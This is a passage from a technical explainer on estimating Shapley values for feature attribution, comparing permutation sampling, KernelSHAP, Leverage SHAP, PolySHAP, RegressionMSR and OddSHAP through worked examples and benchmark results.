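The estimate for $x_1$ is twice the exact value because $x_1$ came after $x_2$ in both shuffles. It contributes 4 when it comes after $x_2$ and 0 when it comes before. Over many shuffles, $x_1$ comes after $x_2$ about half the time. Every order is equally likely, so a feature's expected credit is its Shapley value and the estimator is unbiased.

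The attributions add up to the correct total even with two orders. Within one order, each change in output is measured from the previous output, so the changes always add up to $f(x)-f(b)$. Permutation sampling therefore satisfies completeness exactly in every run, whereas GradientSHAP generally satisfies it only on average. Permutation sampling also gives exactly zero in every run to a feature that never changes the output. The other individual attributions can still be inaccurate, as the table shows.

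One ordering takes $d+1$ evaluations. The baseline and the input are the same for every ordering, so $M$ orderings need at most $2 + M(d-1)$ different evaluations.

The standard error of feature $i$'s estimate is $\sigma_i/\sqrt{M}$, where $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of its contribution across orders. In the example, $\sigma_i$ is 2 for $x_1$, about 2.5 for $x_2$ and 1 for $x_3$, so with 100 orderings the standard errors would be 0.2, 0.25 and 0.1. In practice we don't know $\sigma_i$, but we can estimate it from the sampled contributions without running the model again. A feature's contribution varies across orders only if it interacts with other features. In an additive model every feature contributes the same amount in every order, so a single ordering gives the exact answer.

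For marginal Shapley values, we can draw a new baseline from the background distribution for each ordering. The estimate remains unbiased because marginal Shapley values are baseline Shapley values averaged over that distribution. Each ordering still takes at most $d+1$ evaluations, but differences between baselines add to the variance. The attributions sum to $f(x)$ minus the average output over the baselines drawn.

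### One feature at a time or all together

In 2010, Štrumbelj and Kononenko applied this kind of sampling to machine-learning models, estimating each feature's Shapley value separately. For each sample, their method shuffles the features, treats those ahead of feature $i$ as present, and evaluates the model with and without $i$. Each sampled contribution therefore takes two evaluations. The algorithm above, by Castro and colleagues, uses most evaluations twice, because the output after one feature's switch is also the output before the next one's. Chen and colleagues note in their 2022 survey that this halves the number of evaluations and guarantees completeness.

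Shapley values estimated separately for each feature generally don't add up to the correct total. Dividing the gap equally among the features fixes this. The corrected estimates are always at least as close to the true values in Euclidean distance as the original estimates, because the true values lie on the plane where the attributions have the correct sum, and the correction moves the estimates to the nearest point on that plane. However, the correction also gives a small nonzero attribution to features the model ignores.

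Estimating each feature separately allows features to have different numbers of samples. One sample is enough for a feature that contributes the same amount in every order, but a feature with many interactions may need thousands. The total squared error for a given number of samples is smallest when each feature's share is proportional to $\sigma_i$, the standard deviation of its sampled contributions. *Adaptive sampling*, which Štrumbelj and Kononenko added in 2014, estimates these standard deviations during sampling and gives more samples to the features whose contributions vary most.

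Suppose a model has 110 features but its output depends on only ten, whose contributions vary equally. With 22,000 evaluations, the all-together version can go through about 200 orderings, so each relevant feature gets 200 contributions. The separate version can collect 11,000 contributions, or 100 per feature if it divides them equally. If it detects the 100 irrelevant features after a few samples each, it can use nearly all its evaluations on the other ten and collect almost 1,100 contributions for each. Without the irrelevant features, the all-together version would be about twice as efficient as the separate one, and adaptive sampling would not help.

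### Stratified sampling

In a random ordering, feature $i$ is equally likely to arrive in any position, so the number of features ahead of it is equally likely to be anything from 0 to $d-1$. We can therefore write its Shapley value as an average of averages, one for each coalition size:

$$\phi_i=\frac1d\sum_{k=0}^{d-1}\mathbb{E}\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\,\big|\,|S|=k\bigr].$$

In plain sampling, the number of coalitions of each size is random. *Stratified sampling* draws a chosen number of each size, averages the feature's contributions within each size, and then averages those means with equal weights. The estimate is still unbiased, and differences between the mean contributions at different sizes no longer add to its error.

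Stratified sampling helps most when a feature's contribution depends mainly on how many other features are present. Suppose a model with 100 features outputs 1 if at least 50 of them are present and 0 otherwise. A feature contributes 1 if it is added 50th and 0 otherwise, so its Shapley value is 0.01. With 100 random orderings, there is a 37% chance that a given feature is never added 50th, in which case its estimate is zero. Stratified sampling with one coalition of each size always gives exactly 0.01.

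The number of samples can differ between sizes. The best allocation, called Neyman allocation, is again proportional to the standard deviation, this time within each size. *Shapley Value on Uncertain Data* (2026) credits Castro and colleagues with the version that uses an optimum allocation, following earlier work on stratification by Maleki and colleagues. If the standard deviations are unknown, adaptive schemes estimate them during sampling, as *Relation-Stratified Sampling for Shapley Values Estimation in Relational Databases* (2025) explains.

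With many features, even the minimum sample takes a lot of computation. Each of the $d$ features has $d$ possible coalition sizes, so covering every size once for each feature takes $d^2$ contributions, or 10,000 for 100 features and 100 million for 10,000 features.

Choosing the orderings more carefully can also reduce the error. *Sampling Permutations for Shapley Value Estimation* (2021) uses kernel herding, which picks each new ordering so that the whole sample represents the set of all orderings as evenly as possible. Under certain conditions, the error then falls in proportion to $1/M$ instead of $1/\sqrt M$, but the time to choose the orderings grows with $M^2$. Chen and colleagues report that paired sampling, which also evaluates the complement of each sampled coalition, came close to the best results in practice and is much simpler.

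### Sampling from the multilinear extension

Okhrati and Lipani (2020) introduced another sampling method, based on the integral of the multilinear extension, in *A Multilinear Sampling Algorithm to Estimate Shapley Values*. The method chooses a probability $q$ between 0 and 1, includes each of the other features with probability $q$, and records feature $i$'s marginal contribution to the resulting coalition. The estimate is the average of these contributions over coalitions and values of $q$.

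If $q$ is uniformly random, it acts as feature $i$'s arrival time, so this method is another form of permutation sampling. Chen and colleagues found that the two methods had very similar errors.

The original algorithm instead takes $q$ at fixed, equally spaced points and combines the results with the trapezoid rule, a standard approximation to an integral. This spreads the samples evenly, much like stratification, but it introduces a bias. For example, if the model is the product of 100 features, all 1 in the input and 0 in the baseline, feature $i$ contributes 1 only if all 99 others are present, which has probability $q^{99}$. The average over $q$ is 0.01, the Shapley value. But with the points 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, the trapezoid rule gives 0.05, because the probability is almost zero at every point except the last, which has a weight of 0.05. Every attribution is then five times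 too large, and they add up to 5 instead of 1. Reducing this error requires a finer grid, not more coalitions at each point.

*On Importance Sampling and Multilinear Extensions for Approximating Shapley Values* (Pollmann and Staudacher, 2026) explains why the method, also known as Owen sampling, is biased, and proposes unbiased alternatives that use stratified and importance sampling. One way to remove the bias is to divide the range from 0 to 1 into equal intervals and draw $q$ at random within each. This keeps the values of $q$ well spread while allowing every value to occur.

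In *Leverage-Enhanced Sampling Owen Method for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Liu, Parilina and Zhao (2026) keep a fixed grid but replace the trapezoid rule with the usually more accurate Simpson's rule, and stratify the coalitions by size at each point. They acknowledge that their estimator is approximate rather than unbiased. Their value function is the performance of a model retrained on only the coalition's features, so the attributions describe a feature's importance for the whole dataset instead of a single prediction. For a gradient-boosted tree model on a dataset with 15 features, the exact calculation took about 12 minutes, while their method took 15 seconds and gave the same seven highest-ranked features.

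Liu and colleagues measured quality by removing features in order of importance and recording how quickly the retrained model's performance fell. This score doesn't measure estimation error. On a census dataset, their method scored better than the exact Shapley values (0.0732 versus 0.0700), even though the exact values have no estimation error. Their largest dataset had 121 features, too many to compute exact values, so its results don't show how accurate the estimates were.

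### A benchmark with 10, 79 and 280 features

Chen and colleagues measured the estimation error of these methods in a 2022 survey. They trained boosted tree models, for which TreeSHAP computes exact Shapley values, on three datasets: diabetes progression (10 features), five-year mortality (79 features) and the number of comments on blog posts (280 features). For each dataset, they explained one input against one baseline and repeated every estimate 100 times.

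The table shows the mean squared error after 100,000 evaluations, calculated by adding the reported bias and variance components. The outputs have different units, so the errors are comparable only within a column. KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values by regression.

| Method | 10 features | 79 features | 280 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation, all features together | 0.121 | 0.00164 | 248 |
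| Permutation, one feature at a time | 0.281 | 0.00325 | 537 |
| Permutation, one at a time, adaptive | 0.230 | 0.00103 | 59 |
| Multilinear, one at a time, adaptive | 0.189 | 0.00069 | 41 |
| Permutation, all together, paired | 0.094 | 0.00027 | 80 |
| KernelSHAP, paired | 0.060 | 0.00021 | 77 |

Estimating features separately about doubles the error on all three datasets, as we would expect if each contribution takes twice as much computation. Paired KernelSHAP has the lowest error on the two smaller datasets. On the largest, adaptive sampling reduces the error of separate permutation estimates by a factor of nine, and both adaptive methods have lower error than paired KernelSHAP.

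Adaptive sampling needs a fairly large number of evaluations because it must first find out which features vary. On the blog data, it couldn't produce an estimate for every feature with 1,000 evaluations. With 5,000, adaptive permutation sampling still had a larger error than paired KernelSHAP (about 2,560 against 1,810), but with 10,000 its error was smaller.

Comparing the squared bias with the variance also distinguishes real bias from apparent bias. For all-together permutation sampling on the blog data, the squared bias was 2.1 and the variance 246. With 100 repetitions, even an unbiased method would show a squared bias of about a hundredth of its variance, so the 2.1 is just noise. The adaptive multilinear method, which used a fixed grid, had a squared bias of 719 after 5,000 evaluations, larger than its variance of 385. After 100,000 evaluations, its squared bias had fallen to 0.7.

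Chen and colleagues suspected that adaptive sampling did well on the blog data because many of its 280 features had little effect or no interactions. To test this, they added 100 features that the model ignored to the diabetes data. The true attributions of the original ten features stayed the same, but all the methods converged more slowly, and the adaptive ones slowed down least. This supports their explanation that adaptive sampling helps when only some features' contributions vary, not simply when there are many features. It would help much less on a model with hundreds of strongly interacting features.

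The benchmark is limited because its three models were all tree ensembles, and the one input tested from each may not be typical. The diabetes model also has only ten features, so with one baseline, 1,024 evaluations give the exact values and 100,000 samples are unnecessary.

By 2026, newer methods had much smaller errors than permutation sampling for the same number of evaluations. Fumagalli and colleagues compared estimators using about 100 evaluations per feature. On four problems with 60 to 101 features, the mean squared error of permutation sampling was roughly 20 to 80 times that of their own method, which fits a function to the sampled coalitions.

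In their experiments, reusing evaluations more heavily didn't always help. SVARM, another sampling method, updates every feature's estimate with each coalition it evaluates, instead of using differences between neighbouring coalitions. It had a lower error than permutation sampling on a language model with 14 features and an image model with 16, but its error was more than five times as high on the dataset with 101 features. This is probably because subtracting the outputs for two coalitions that differ by one feature cancels much of the variation due to the other features, which matters more when there are many of them.

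### The cost of many features

The number of orderings needed for a given absolute error grows surprisingly slowly with $d$. Jansma gives a bound that makes no assumptions about the model except that each feature's contributions lie within a range of width $r$. All $d$ estimates are within $\varepsilon$ of the true values with probability at least $1-\delta$ if

$$M\ge\frac{r^2}{2\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{2d}{\delta}.$$

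If the output is a probability, contributions lie between −1 and 1, so $r=2$. For errors of at most 0.05 with 95% probability, the bound requires 6,636 orderings for 100 features and 10,320 for 10,000 features. Longer orderings also need more model evaluations, so the total number of evaluations increases from about 660,000 to 103 million. The bound covers the worst case, and most models need fewer orderings.

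An absolute error of 0.05 also matters more when there are more features, because the attributions share a fixed total. If the output rises by 1 between the baseline and the input, the average attribution is 0.01 with 100 features and 0.0001 with 10,000. Tamine, Vono and colleagues (2026) make a similar point about dividing credit among datasets in *An Asymptotic Analysis of the Shapley Value for Dataset Valuation*. Under their assumptions, one dataset's Shapley value typically shrinks in proportion to $(\log n)/n$ as the number of datasets $n$ grows, so an estimator's absolute error must shrink faster than that to keep the relative error small.

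How much this increases the number of evaluations depends on the interactions between features. An additive model with 10,000 features needs only one ordering. A model that outputs 1 only when at least half its features are present is at the other extreme. To estimate each of its attributions with a standard error of 10% of the attribution's value, plain permutation sampling needs 9,900 orderings for 100 features, or about a million evaluations. For 10,000 features it needs about a million orderings, or 10 billion evaluations, which would take more than 11 days at 10,000 evaluations a second.

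For a 224 by 224 image with one feature per pixel, a single ordering takes 50,177 evaluations and gives one contribution per pixel. A hundred orderings take about 5 million evaluations. GradientSHAP with 200 draws takes only 200 forward and 200 backward passes. However, permutation sampling gives an unbiased estimate of the Shapley value, so additional evaluations reduce its expected squared error unless the estimate is already exact.

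## Estimating Shapley values by regression and fitted surrogates

Regression methods use each coalition's value to estimate all $d$ attributions at once, whereas permutation sampling uses it for at most two. They evaluate $v$ on a random sample of coalitions, fit a simpler function (a *surrogate*) to the results, and compute the surrogate's Shapley values. KernelSHAP, the best-known of these methods, fits a linear function.

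### The regression theorem

A linear surrogate has one coefficient $\beta_i$ per feature and predicts the value of a coalition $S$ as $v(\emptyset)+\sum_{i\in S}\beta_i$. Its Shapley values are its coefficients, because each feature adds the same amount in every order. Most value functions aren't linear, so we might expect the coefficients to be only rough approximations to the Shapley values of $v$. But if the fit covers all coalitions and weights them correctly, the two are exactly equal. The correct fit minimises

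$$\sum_{0<|S|<d}\pi(|S|)\Bigl(v(S)-v(\emptyset)-\sum_{i\in S}\beta_i\Bigr)^2,\qquad \pi(s)=\frac{d-1}{\binom ds\,s\,(d-s)},$$

subject to the condition that the coefficients add up to $v(N)-v(\emptyset)$. Here $\binom ds$ is the number of coalitions of size $s$. The weight function $\pi$ is the *Shapley kernel*. It is infinite for the empty and the full coalition, so the surrogate has to match $v$ exactly on both, which is what the condition on the sum ensures. Lundberg and Lee presented this theorem in 2017 and discovered while writing the paper that economists had published an equivalent result in 1988.

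With four features, the weights are:

| Coalition size | Number of coalitions | Weight of each | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1/4 | 1 |
| 2 | 6 | 1/8 | 3/4 |
| 3 | 4 | 1/4 | 1 |

Very small and very large coalitions get the most weight, and the difference grows quickly with $d$. With 100 features, a coalition of one feature has weight 0.01, while a coalition of 50 has weight of about $4\times10^{-31}$.

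The theorem holds even when the surrogate fits poorly. The game from the permutation-sampling example, $f=4x_1x_2+2x_2x_3+x_3$ at (1, 1, 1) with a baseline of zero, has Shapley values of 2, 3 and 2. With three features, all the weights are 1/3.

| Coalition | {1} | {2} | {3} | {1, 2} | {1, 3} | {2, 3} |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Linear fit with coefficients 2, 3, 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 5 |

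The linear function overestimates the value of every coalition by between 1 and 3. Even so, no other coefficients that add up to 7 give a smaller squared error.

We can see why the weights work by solving the regression. The kernel treats all features alike, and this symmetry gives a simple solution:

$$\beta_i=\frac{v(N)-v(\emptyset)}{d}+\frac{d}{d-1}\,(c_i-\bar c),\qquad c_i=\sum_{S\ni i,\;S\neq N}\pi(|S|)\,v(S),$$

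where $\bar c$ is the average of the $c_i$. Each feature gets an equal share of the total, plus or minus an adjustment for how well the coalitions containing it do. Collecting the terms in $v(S)$ for a coalition of size $s$ that contains $i$ gives a weight of $(s-1)!\,(d-s)!/d!$. This is the weight of $v(S)$ in the Shapley formula, and the weights for coalitions without $i$ match in the same way.

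### How KernelSHAP estimates the fit

The full regression needs all $2^d$ values, so KernelSHAP uses a sample:

1. Draw $m$ coalitions, each with a probability proportional to its kernel weight.
2. Evaluate $v$ on these coalitions and on the empty and full ones.
3. Find the coefficients that add up to $v(N)-v(\emptyset)$ and have the smallest squared error on the sample.

The third step uses no weights because the sampling probabilities already account for them. To satisfy the condition on the sum, we can replace the last coefficient with the total minus the others, leaving an ordinary regression with $d-1$ unknowns. The sample must therefore contain at least $d-1$ coalitions that give independent equations.

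Unbiased KernelSHAP estimates the sums $c_i$ in the solution directly from the sample, without regression, but it is much less accurate in practice. In the 2026 benchmark by Fumagalli and colleagues, its mean squared error on a problem with 79 features was about 75 times that of a regression with the same number of coalitions. *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (Liu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) explains the difference. The leading term in the regression's error depends on the *residuals*, the differences between $v$ and its best linear fit, while the direct estimate's error depends on the size of $v$ itself. If $v$ is linear, the regression is exact as soon as the sample determines the coefficients, but the direct estimate still has random error.

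The regression estimate converges to the Shapley values as $m$ grows, but we can't call it unbiased because it doesn't always exist. Mayer and Wüthrich (2025), in *Shapley Values*, point out that any finite sample has some chance of leaving the coefficients undetermined, for example by drawing the same coalition every time. They also prove that, for large samples, the estimate's error is approximately normal and shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt m$. Their formula for the standard deviation uses quantities that we can estimate from the sample, so we can compute error bars without more model evaluations. In a test with four features, the formula's predictions agreed well with the actual spread over 1,000 repetitions, even at 256 samples, the smallest size tested. However, a game with four features has only 16 coalitions, so we can't infer much from this test about how large a sample we need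 with many features.

Unlike permutation sampling, regression on a sample of coalitions usually gives small nonzero attributions to features that the model ignores, because such a feature may by chance be present more often in coalitions whose values are above the linear fit.

Lundberg and Lee compared KernelSHAP with permutation sampling and LIME on two decision trees, one that used all 10 of its features and one that used only 3 of 100. For one input and one feature per tree, they repeated each estimate 200 times at various sample sizes. KernelSHAP was more accurate than permutation sampling for the same number of model evaluations. LIME's values could differ considerably from the Shapley values.

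The comparison favoured KernelSHAP in two ways. Lundberg and Lee fitted the regression with a lasso, which sets many coefficients to zero and so suits a tree that does not use 97 of its features. They also used the less efficient version of permutation sampling, which estimates each feature's Shapley value separately. The result is now mainly of historical interest because both kinds of method have improved.

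### Paired sampling and the odd part of the game

The most effective improvement to KernelSHAP is *paired sampling*, which evaluates every sampled coalition $S$ together with its complement $\bar S$. Researchers used it for years without a general explanation of why it works so well. The OddSHAP paper by Fumagalli and colleagues gives one. Any value function is the sum of an *odd* part, which changes sign when present and absent features swap roles, and an *even* part, which stays the same:

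$$v_{\text{odd}}(S)=\frac{v(S)-v(\bar S)}2,\qquad v_{\text{even}}(S)=\frac{v(S)+v(\bar S)}2 .$$

The Shapley values of $v$ depend only on its odd part, because the contributions to the even part cancel when each order of arrival is paired with its reverse. If feature $i$ arrives after the features in $P$ in one order, it arrives after all the features outside $P\cup\{i\}$ in the reverse order. For an even function, feature $i$'s contributions in the two orders are $v(P\cup\{i\})-v(P)$ and $v(P)-v(P\cup\{i\})$, which sum to zero. Every feature's average contribution to the even part is therefore zero.

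The following game has two features, with Shapley values of (3 + 7)/2 = 5 and (1 + 5)/2 = 3.

| | $v$ | Odd part | Even part |
|---|---|---|---|
| No features | 0 | −4 | 4 |
| Feature 1 only | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Feature 2 only | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| Both features | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Shapley value of feature 1 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Shapley value of feature 2 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

In $v$, feature 1 contributes 3 if it is added first and 7 if it is added second, while in the odd part it contributes 5 in either order.

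Subtracting the complement's value from a coalition's value also makes every interaction between two features linear. Let $z_i$ be 1 if feature $i$ is present and 0 otherwise. An interaction between features 1 and 2 contributes a multiple of $z_1z_2$ to the coalition's value and the same multiple of $(1-z_1)(1-z_2)$ to the complement's. The products differ by $z_1+z_2-1$, which is linear. If no interaction involves more than two features, the odd part of the value function is therefore linear, and paired KernelSHAP is exact once the sample determines the coefficients.

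We can check this on the game with three features, whose full value is 7. Suppose the sample consists of {1} with its complement {2, 3}, and {2} with its complement {1, 3}. The value of 0 for {1} would give $\beta_1=0$. The coefficients must add up to 7, so the value of 3 for {2, 3} would give $\beta_1=7-3=4$. The best fit is the average, 2. The second pair would give 0 and 6 for $\beta_2$, so the best fit is 3, which leaves 2 for $\beta_3$. All three are the exact Shapley values. Without the complements, {1} and {2} would give coefficients of 0, 0 and 7.

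Mayer and Wüthrich proved that paired KernelSHAP is exact when a model's interactions involve at most two features. They also proved that paired permutation sampling, which uses each order together with its reverse, needs only one pair to be exact for these models. For example, the order 2, 1, 3 gives features 1, 2 and 3 credits of 4, 0 and 3, and the reverse order, 3, 1, 2, gives them 0, 6 and 1. The averages, 2, 3 and 2, are the exact Shapley values.

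Pairing doesn't make the estimate exact when three or more features interact. For $f=x_1x_2x_3$, the same two pairs give attributions of 1/2, 1/2 and 0 instead of 1/3 each. But *PolySHAP* (Fumagalli, Witter and Musco, 2026) showed that, for any game, a linear fit to paired samples gives the same attributions as a fit that also includes a term for every pair of features, provided the sample determines all the coefficients. With 100 features, the larger fit has 4,950 extra terms, so pairing saves a great deal of computation.

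In most tests, pairing reduces the error substantially. In *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*, Musco and Witter (2024) found that it cut the error of a regression estimate by a factor of about four or more at every sample size they tried. It isn't guaranteed to help, because each pair uses two evaluations to provide one value of the odd part. In *Adalina*, Li, Yu and Low (2026) showed that pairing reduces the error of unbiased KernelSHAP if the product $v(S)\,v(\bar S)$ is positive on average. The product is always positive for a model that outputs probabilities above zero, but its average may not be positive if the outputs take both signs.

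### Leverage SHAP

KernelSHAP samples coalitions in proportion to their weights in the regression, a reasonable choice that Musco and Witter nevertheless describe as heuristic. Their method, Leverage SHAP, uses *leverage scores* instead. In a regression, the leverage score of an observation measures how strongly the fitted value for that observation depends on its own observed value. An observation has a high score if few others carry the same information, so leaving it out of the sample is risky. If $X$ is the matrix with one row per observation, the score of the row $x_S$ is

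$$\ell_S=x_S\,(X^\top X)^{+}\,x_S^\top,$$

where $^{+}$ denotes a generalised inverse.

Computing these scores usually requires the whole matrix, which here has $2^d-2$ rows. But the symmetry of the kernel makes $X^\top X$ very simple. Once we remove the condition on the sum by centring each row, $X^\top X$ is a multiple of the identity in the remaining $d-1$ directions. The score is then proportional to the squared length of the row, which is proportional to $\pi(s)\,s(d-s)$. The factor $s(d-s)$ cancels the one in the kernel, which gives

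$$\ell_S=\frac{1}{\binom{d}{|S|}} .$$

The leverage scores for each coalition size add up to 1, so sampling by leverage means choosing a size from 1 to $d-1$ with equal probability, then a random coalition of that size. With 100 features, every size gets about 1% of the samples, whereas KernelSHAP draws about 20% from sizes 1 and 99 combined and only 0.4% from size 50. Leverage SHAP still minimises the kernel-weighted error, so it reweights each sampled coalition in the fit to correct for its sampling probability.

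Musco and Witter proved that Leverage SHAP needs a number of evaluations that grows only slightly faster than $d$. With on the order of

$$d\log\frac d\delta+\frac{d}{\epsilon\delta}$$

evaluations of $v$, there is a probability of at least $1-\delta$ that the estimates $\hat\phi$ satisfy

$$\sum_i(\hat\phi_i-\phi_i)^2\le\epsilon\,\gamma\sum_i\phi_i^2 .$$

The constant $\gamma$ measures the error of the best linear fit to the game relative to the size of the fitted values, so it is zero for a linear game and large for a game dominated by interactions. In experiments, the estimates also became less accurate as $\gamma$ increased. The theorem limits the total squared error over all features, whereas the bound for permutation sampling in the previous section limits the error in each feature. An error of 0.05 in each of 10,000 features would satisfy the per-feature bound, but the total squared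 error would be 25.

The table shows median errors from Musco and Witter's tests on tree ensembles, with 10 coalitions per feature and 100 runs. An error of 1 means that the sum of the squared errors equals the sum of the squared attributions. The SHAP package's version of KernelSHAP uses paired sampling and avoids repeated coalitions by evaluating every coalition of a given size when there are enough samples. Leverage SHAP also uses paired sampling and avoids repeated coalitions.

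| Dataset | Plain KernelSHAP | KernelSHAP in the SHAP package | Leverage SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.0237 | 0.0037 | 0.0010 |
| Census income | 0.0412 | 0.0049 | 0.0010 |
| Health survey | 0.0380 | 0.0041 | 0.0023 |
| Crime rates | 0.0876 | 0.0161 | 0.0092 |

For the health survey, the typical error is about 19% of the size of the attributions with plain KernelSHAP, 6% with the package's version and 5% with Leverage SHAP. Pairing and avoiding repeats account for most of the improvement. Avoiding repeats makes little difference when there are many features, because random coalitions rarely coincide. The version of Leverage SHAP that Musco and Witter tested also fixes the number of coalitions of each size in advance. Their proof doesn't strictly cover this change, but they expect the guarantee to hold.

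The first finite-sample guarantees for KernelSHAP itself came in 2025, from Tyler Chen and co-authors. Liu and colleagues then studied when the mean squared error can be treated as proportional to $1/m$. The error also has a remainder, which shrinks faster with $m$ but may be large when there are many features. They proved that the remainder is negligible once $m$ is on the order of $d\log^4d$ for KernelSHAP and $d\log^2d$ for Leverage SHAP. The proof assumes that $v$ is bounded and that the $1/m$ term is not unusually small, and it applies to a version of the fit with a small penalty on large coefficients. With 100 features, the two sample sizes differ by a factor of about 21, ignoring unknown constants. These are only sufficient conditions, so they don't prove that KernelSHAP needs more samples.

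### Surrogates with interactions

The error of a regression estimate depends on how closely the surrogate fits $v$, so a more flexible surrogate can reduce the error. We must still be able to compute the surrogate's Shapley values quickly, which is possible for polynomials and tree ensembles.

PolySHAP adds interaction terms to the linear function. Each term adds a coefficient $\alpha_T$ to the prediction if all features in a group $T$ are present. These terms are multiples of the simple games in the proof of Shapley's theorem, so the features in $T$ share $\alpha_T$ equally. A feature's attribution is the sum of its shares. In the example $4x_1x_2+2x_2x_3+x_3$, features 1 and 2 get 2 each from the first term, features 2 and 3 get 1 each from the second, and feature 3 gets 1 from the last. The totals are again 2, 3 and 2.

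Fumagalli and colleagues proved that PolySHAP converges to the Shapley values of $v$ whichever interactions it includes. This holds because a weighted least-squares fit is a projection, which finds the nearest function in a set. Projecting $v$ onto the polynomials and then onto the linear functions gives the same answer as projecting it directly onto the linear functions, and by the regression theorem, this answer contains the Shapley values. Omitting an important interaction makes the estimate noisier but leaves no lasting bias.

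The number of terms limits PolySHAP when there are many features. Paired sampling already accounts for interactions between two features, so PolySHAP is more accurate only if it includes groups of three. With 100 features, there are 161,700 such groups. The fit needs more samples than terms, and its running time grows with the square of the number of terms. In tests on 15 games, PolySHAP with all groups of three was the most accurate method on five games with 8 to 30 features. With 60 or more features, it could include only a few of these groups, and the improvement was modest.

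*RegressionMSR* uses a boosted tree ensemble as its surrogate. The inputs to the trees are the 0s and 1s that record which features are present, and TreeSHAP computes the ensemble's Shapley values exactly. Trees can find important interactions without a list of candidates, but the fitted ensemble $h$ generally doesn't match $v$, so its Shapley values may be wrong however many samples we use. RegressionMSR therefore adds a correction. By linearity, the Shapley values of $v$ are those of $h$ plus those of the residual $v-h$, which we can estimate from the sampled coalitions $S_1,\dots,S_m$:

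$$\hat\phi_i=\phi_i(h)+\frac1m\sum_{t=1}^m\frac{\rho_i(S_t)}{q(S_t)}\bigl[v(S_t)-h(S_t)\bigr].$$

Here $\rho_i(S)$ is the weight of $v(S)$ in the Shapley formula for feature $i$ (positive if $S$ contains $i$ and negative otherwise), and $q(S)$ is the probability of drawing $S$.

Suppose a surrogate for the two-feature game above predicts 0, 3, 1 and 4 instead of the true values 0, 3, 1 and 8. Its Shapley values are 3 and 1. The residual is 4 when both features are present and 0 otherwise, so correcting for it adds 2 to each Shapley value and gives the correct values, 5 and 3. If we fit $h$ on separate samples, the estimate is unbiased even if $h$ is poor. A good $h$ leaves small residuals, so the estimate has little random error.

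### OddSHAP

OddSHAP, which Fumagalli and colleagues built on the odd-part result, keeps PolySHAP's regression but includes far fewer terms. The products used in PolySHAP are neither odd nor even, so OddSHAP uses *Fourier* terms instead. The term for a group $T$ is $+1$ if an even number of its members are present and $-1$ if an odd number are present. Replacing a coalition with its complement changes the term's sign if $T$ has an odd number of members and leaves it the same otherwise. Terms for groups with an even number of features therefore belong to the even part, and OddSHAP can ignore them.

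The algorithm draws paired coalitions and fits a boosted tree ensemble to their values. From the ensemble, it selects the odd-sized groups of three or more features with the largest Fourier coefficients. It then regresses the odd part of $v$ on the terms for these groups and one term per feature. The trees only help to choose the terms, so a poor ensemble makes the estimate noisier but doesn't cause a bias that persists as more coalitions are drawn.

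By default, OddSHAP includes one term for every ten sampled coalitions. With 10,000 coalitions, or about 1,000 terms, OddSHAP reduced the error by a factor of 6 to 62 compared with Leverage SHAP. Adding many more terms eventually made the estimates worse because the regression overfit. With fewer than $10d$ coalitions, OddSHAP skips the regression and returns the Shapley values of the trees, without the correction that RegressionMSR would apply.

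The methods behave differently as the sample grows to include every coalition:

| Method | Surrogate | Converges to the Shapley values? |
|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP, Leverage SHAP | Linear | Yes |
| PolySHAP | Linear plus chosen interactions | Yes |
| OddSHAP | Linear plus chosen odd Fourier terms | Yes |
| RegressionMSR | Boosted trees, corrected | Yes |
| Boosted trees alone | Boosted trees | Only if the trees match the game |
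| FourierSHAP | A small number of Fourier terms | Only if those terms match the game |

### A benchmark with 14 to 101 features

Fumagalli and colleagues tested OddSHAP on eight games, with 30 predictions per game. The table shows mean squared errors for five of the games, at roughly 70 to 110 coalitions per feature. The text and image games use neural networks, and the others use boosted trees. As in the earlier benchmark, errors are comparable only within a column.

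| Method | Text (14) | Image (16) | Cancer (30) | Health survey (79) | Crime (101) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation sampling | 6.2e-4 | 1.2e-4 | 1.1e-4 | 3.5e-3 | 2.7 |
| Leverage SHAP | 7.7e-5 | 3.5e-5 | 3.2e-5 | 6.2e-4 | 0.75 |
| Boosted trees alone | 3.6e-4 | 4.6e-5 | 4.2e-4 | 7.0e-4 | 5.3 |
| RegressionMSR | 3.1e-5 | 1.0e-5 | 3.0e-4 | 2.4e-4 | 0.56 |
| OddSHAP | 4.6e-5 | 1.3e-5 | 4.2e-6 | 5.8e-5 | 0.13 |

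On the health survey, Leverage SHAP had about a sixth of the error of permutation sampling, and OddSHAP had about a tenth of the error of Leverage SHAP. If its error falls in proportion to $1/m$, permutation sampling would need about 60 times as many coalitions to match OddSHAP. The correction in RegressionMSR reduced the error of the boosted trees in all five games, by a factor of about nine on the crime data.

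These counts understate the number of model evaluations. The tabular games use marginal values with 50 background inputs, so each coalition takes 50 evaluations. The 5,864 coalitions for the health survey take about 293,000 evaluations.

The results for many features also come from tree ensembles, which suit OddSHAP. A tree ensemble's value function is a sum of trees, so the boosted trees that OddSHAP fits are good at finding the important interactions. On the two neural networks, RegressionMSR was slightly more accurate than OddSHAP. Both networks had at most 16 features, few enough to compute the exact Shapley values by evaluating every coalition, so the benchmark doesn't show how well OddSHAP works for neural networks with many features.

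FFD-RD, another method in the benchmark, can be much more accurate for some types of model than for others. It evaluates a fixed set of coalitions, whose number grows with $d^2$, and assumes that no interaction involves more than four features. Its error was 6.4e-7 on the cancer data, less than a sixth of OddSHAP's, but 1.6e-3 on the text model, more than twice that of permutation sampling. Fumagalli and colleagues found that interactions of five or more features were largely negligible in the tree models but substantial in the neural networks.

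### The cost of the fit for images

The largest game in the benchmark had 101 features, while an image of a handwritten digit has 784 pixels and a 224 by 224 image has 50,176. Lundberg and Lee applied KernelSHAP to individual pixels of handwritten digits, using 50,000 samples, or about 64 per pixel. For larger images, the regression itself takes a lot of computation.

A linear fit takes time proportional to $md^2$ and usually stores a $d$ by $d$ matrix. OddSHAP's fit takes time proportional to $m^3$, because the number of terms grows with $m$. The table gives rough computing requirements for 100 coalitions per feature, assuming 8 bytes for each number in the matrix.

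| | 101 features | 784 features | 50,176 features |
|---|---|---|---|
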